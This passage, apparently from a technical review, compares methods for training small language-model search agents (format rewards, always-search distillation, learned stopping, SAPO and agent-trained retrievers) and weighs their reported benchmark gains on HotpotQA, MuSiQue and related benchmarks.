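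The same research group then found that a small change to the reward removed much of the problem. In the version they tested on this model, a wrong answer earned 0.2 if the run had used the tags correctly, and a right answer earned 0.8 if the run had not (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*).

| Exact match, 3B | One search | Search-R1, base model | Search-R1 with format reward, base model |
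|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 34.8% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| TriviaQA | 54.4% | 58.7% | 60.7% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 28.4% | 37.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 22.6% | 27.3% | 38.7% |
| MuSiQue | 4.7% | 4.9% | 15.0% |
| Bamboogle | 8.0% | 8.8% | 32.3% |

The format reward added about 2 points on the single-hop benchmarks and between 9 and 24 on the multi-hop ones, although it didn't reward a second search. The researchers think the reward helped because base models are poor at following the instructions for calling a search engine. A query with a broken tag returns no passages, so the model gets little chance to learn what a good search can do.

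With the format reward, the 3-billion-parameter model trailed the 7-billion-parameter one by 6.5 points on HotpotQA, down from 14.9. More than half of the original gap was therefore due to a skill the smaller model had not learned in the first round of training, rather than to its size.

If the original 3-billion-parameter model searched about once per question, it can serve as the missing control. In that case, its training added 2.9 points on HotpotQA without repeated searching, and learning to search repeatedly added another 8.7. This interpretation is based on the pattern of scores, not a count of the model's searches, and it may not apply to larger models.

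The results also depended on the starting model. The format reward barely changed the 3-billion-parameter instruct model's HotpotQA score (32.4% to 32.7%), presumably because that model could already follow the instructions. After the same training, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter base model reached 43.6%, while a model of the same size specialized in reasoning reached only 33.4%. The reasoning model was slow to start searching, so it had few successful searches to learn from.

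Rewarding good retrieval directly was less useful. The researchers gave partial credit for wrong answers if the model had retrieved a passage containing the reference answer. This lowered the 3-billion-parameter base model's HotpotQA score from 37.1% to 32.6% with PPO and raised it by less than a percentage point with GRPO.

### Training a model always to search

Distillation trains a small model to copy a larger one. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer 18,000 HotpotQA training questions with a search tool and kept the runs whose answers had an F1 above 0.65. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to reproduce these runs. Its F1 on HotpotQA rose only from 42.3 to 47.9, and its average number of searches per question only from 1.72 to 1.89.

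The larger model's search runs were probably bad training examples for a smaller model. If the larger model had memorized who directed a film, it could skip that search and look up only the director's birthplace. A small model trained on such runs learns to name directors from memory, and it will often name the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, the Always-Search Policy, changed the training examples. They told the larger model to act as if it knew nothing about the world and to look up every fact. Then they discarded any run that didn't search consistently or that included phrases such as "I remember". Training on the remaining runs raised the small model's F1 to 57.6. In another version, the small model ran its own searches and learned to match the larger model's word probabilities at each point in those runs, which gave an F1 of 56.2. Using one method after the other gave 58.2, the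 same as the untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

| F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 42.3 | 39.8 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary distillation | 47.9 | 44.1 | 25.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, always-search examples | 57.6 | 58.5 | 29.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both always-search methods | 58.2 | 57.8 | 27.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.2 | 58.1 | 32.0 | 16.0 |

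Liu and colleagues' method raised a small model's HotpotQA score 9.7 points above ordinary distillation. Their summary gives this gain as 15.3 points, but that is the gain over the untrained model. The 9.7-point gain is still good evidence about the effect of search behavior, because the two small models copied the same larger model and differed mainly in how consistently their training examples used search. Better-worded answers can't easily explain the gain, since both models had HotpotQA answers to copy. The gain was even larger on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 14.4 points, although all the training questions came from HotpotQA.

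An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved more, from 19.4 to 47.0 on HotpotQA. After training, it scored higher than the untrained model with almost three times as many parameters.

Always-search training also helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model recover from failed searches. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10% of the search results with failures, F1 fell by 12.1 points without this training and by about 2 with it. The extra searches added some time, but the model trained this way still took 3.1 seconds per question, compared with 5.6 for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

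The trained small model matched an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, but size may still matter, since the larger model might also improve with training. The small model also relied on Qwen3-32B to condense its search results. Liu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include an untrained small model with the same strict instruction to look up everything, so it doesn't show whether the instruction alone would be enough. A model that often fails to write a valid query would probably still need some training.

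On harder benchmarks, much of the problem remained. The model trained on always-search examples was no better on BrowseComp-Plus than the one trained with ordinary distillation, and both were about 6 points behind the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. On MuSiQue, the always-search model was almost 3 points behind the 8-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.2 3B scored lower on MuSiQue with always-search examples (14.4) than with ordinary distillation (20.6). Training a model to always search prevents guesses, but it doesn't teach the model which of a question's many clues to pursue. The model may be too small to make that choice well, or it may need practice on longer searches, which HotpotQA questions don't provide.

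### Learning when to stop

Java and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to stop searching once it had enough evidence. They trained it in two stages, using only 1,000 questions per benchmark. The model learned only to search, and a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had not trained wrote the answers.

The first stage taught the model to explore. To create examples, the researchers generated several candidate queries at each step and kept the one that found the most gold evidence. In 90% of the examples, the model had no option to stop before the limit. After this training, it used nearly all the searches it was allowed.

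The second stage used reinforcement learning to cut the unnecessary searches. If a run has enough evidence after $h^*$ searches but continues to $h$, out of a maximum of $B$, its reward is

$$\log\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta},\qquad \Delta=\frac{h-h^*}{B}$$

up to a fixed cap. Suppose the limit is six searches and two are enough. Stopping after three gives 1.6 (before any cap), four gives 0.7, five gives 0 and six gives −0.7. Stopping after exactly two earns the maximum plus a bonus, which is larger for questions that need more searches. A run that stops without enough evidence never gets a positive value from this part of the reward.

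The table gives results on HotpotQA with the E5 retriever and 21 million passages. Recall here means that the reference answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text. A language model judged accuracy. ReAct used a prompt optimized on 100 examples.

| HotpotQA | Recall | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One search | 52.5% | 45.5% | 1.00 |
| Search-R1 | 48.2% | 46.2% | 1.28 |
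| ReAct, prompted | 63.4% | 49.3% | 3.23 |
| FrugalRAG after both stages | 70.4% | 58.5% | 2.89 |

FrugalRAG was 13 points more accurate than one search. The model that wrote its answers had no extra training, so the gain couldn't have come from that model learning HotpotQA's wording. This makes FrugalRAG better evidence than Search-R1 that training a small model to search is useful in itself. However, the answering model also received text from almost three searches, so some of the gain may come from having more to read.

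Most of the improvement in recall over ReAct didn't require training. Making the untrained model search exactly three times for every question raised recall from 63.4% to 67.7%, although ReAct had averaged slightly more searches. ReAct apparently stopped too early on some questions and searched too long on others. With three searches, the model from the exploration stage reached 70.9%, so learning to write better queries added about 3 points.

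The HotpotQA results of Java and colleagues don't support their conclusion that learned stopping consistently beats a fixed number of searches. Always stopping after three searches gave slightly higher recall than learned stopping, 70.9% against 70.4%, with only 0.11 more searches per question. Recall varied by more than a point across three repeated training runs, so this difference is weak evidence that either method is better.

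Learned stopping was more useful on MuSiQue, where the number of hops varies. FrugalRAG averaged 3.3 searches there and reached 53.3% recall, compared with 54.5% for a fixed five searches. It averaged 3.1 searches for two-hop questions, 3.9 for three-hop and 4.2 for four-hop. Training on HotpotQA evidently doesn't have to limit a model to two or three searches, since the version trained on it averaged eight on BrowseComp-Plus. That version got 20.5% right, about twice the score of the much larger Qwen3-32B.

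The advice always to search is compatible with the advice to learn when to stop, because they are about different decisions. Liu and colleagues' models had to choose between searching for a fact and recalling it, and the small ones were bad at judging which facts they could recall. FrugalRAG has to decide whether the text it has found is enough. A small model can do this by reading, which it does better than recalling facts. The two approaches led to similar numbers of searches on HotpotQA, between 2.5 and 2.9 per question.

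### Steadier training and better retrievers in 2026

In reinforcement learning, rewards often rise at first and then collapse. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a weakness in GRPO. Each update weights a word by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If the probability of a word in a useful query has fallen from 20% to 2%, the ratio is 0.1, so a successful run pushes it back up with only a tenth of the usual strength. As more ratios approach zero, the model loses its ability to recover. The paper's method, SAPO, adds a penalty when the ratio gets too low for words in better-than-average runs, which pushes their probabilities back up.

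With SAPO, a 3-billion-parameter instruct model reached 45.6% exact match on HotpotQA and 46.9% on Natural Questions. An untrained model with one search scored 20.1 and 12.1 points lower, so this time the gain was clearly larger on the multi-hop benchmark. The HotpotQA score is also higher than the 43.3% of the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model from 2025. Model size therefore doesn't explain the lower scores of earlier 3-billion-parameter agents either.

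SAPO itself accounts for only part of the reported improvement over Search-R1. The paper's main claim is an average gain of 10.6 points over Search-R1's published scores on seven benchmarks. When the researchers retrained Search-R1 under their own conditions, SAPO's advantage was 4.1 points. Much of the remaining gain probably came from other changes, such as using F1 instead of exact match as the reward.

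In *Beyond Stochastic Exploration*, Hao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to make training steadier by giving the model advice. A language model compares successful and failed runs and writes down what made the difference. The system groups these notes into general strategies and supplies the relevant ones during training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.4% exact match on HotpotQA, against 49.8% for a later version of Search-R1. On MuSiQue the scores were 30.7% and 21.5%, but the training data included 8,000 MuSiQue questions.

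The same experiment shows how much exact match can overstate a trained model's performance. On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 13 points higher by exact match than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025 that had no such training. When Hao and colleagues also accepted longer answers that contained the reference answer, the two models were nearly equal, at 60.4% and 60.5%. On MuSiQue, the same change turned the small model's 6-point lead into a 10-point deficit.

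A better retriever can help without any change to the model. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever trained for search agents, which learns to prefer passages that are relevant to the current query and also lead the agent to a correct final answer. Replacing the E5 retriever with this one raised a trained 7-billion-parameter agent's exact match on HotpotQA from 41.7% to 45.8%, while the score on Natural Questions stayed at about 42%. It also led to about 10% fewer searches on HotpotQA than REPLUG, a retriever trained for single searches. The larger gain on HotpotQA may reflect the training data rather than a particular benefit for multi-hop questions, because the data included HotpotQA but not Natural Questions. TriviaQA, which is mostly single-hop but was also in the training data, gained 4.3 points, about as much as HotpotQA.
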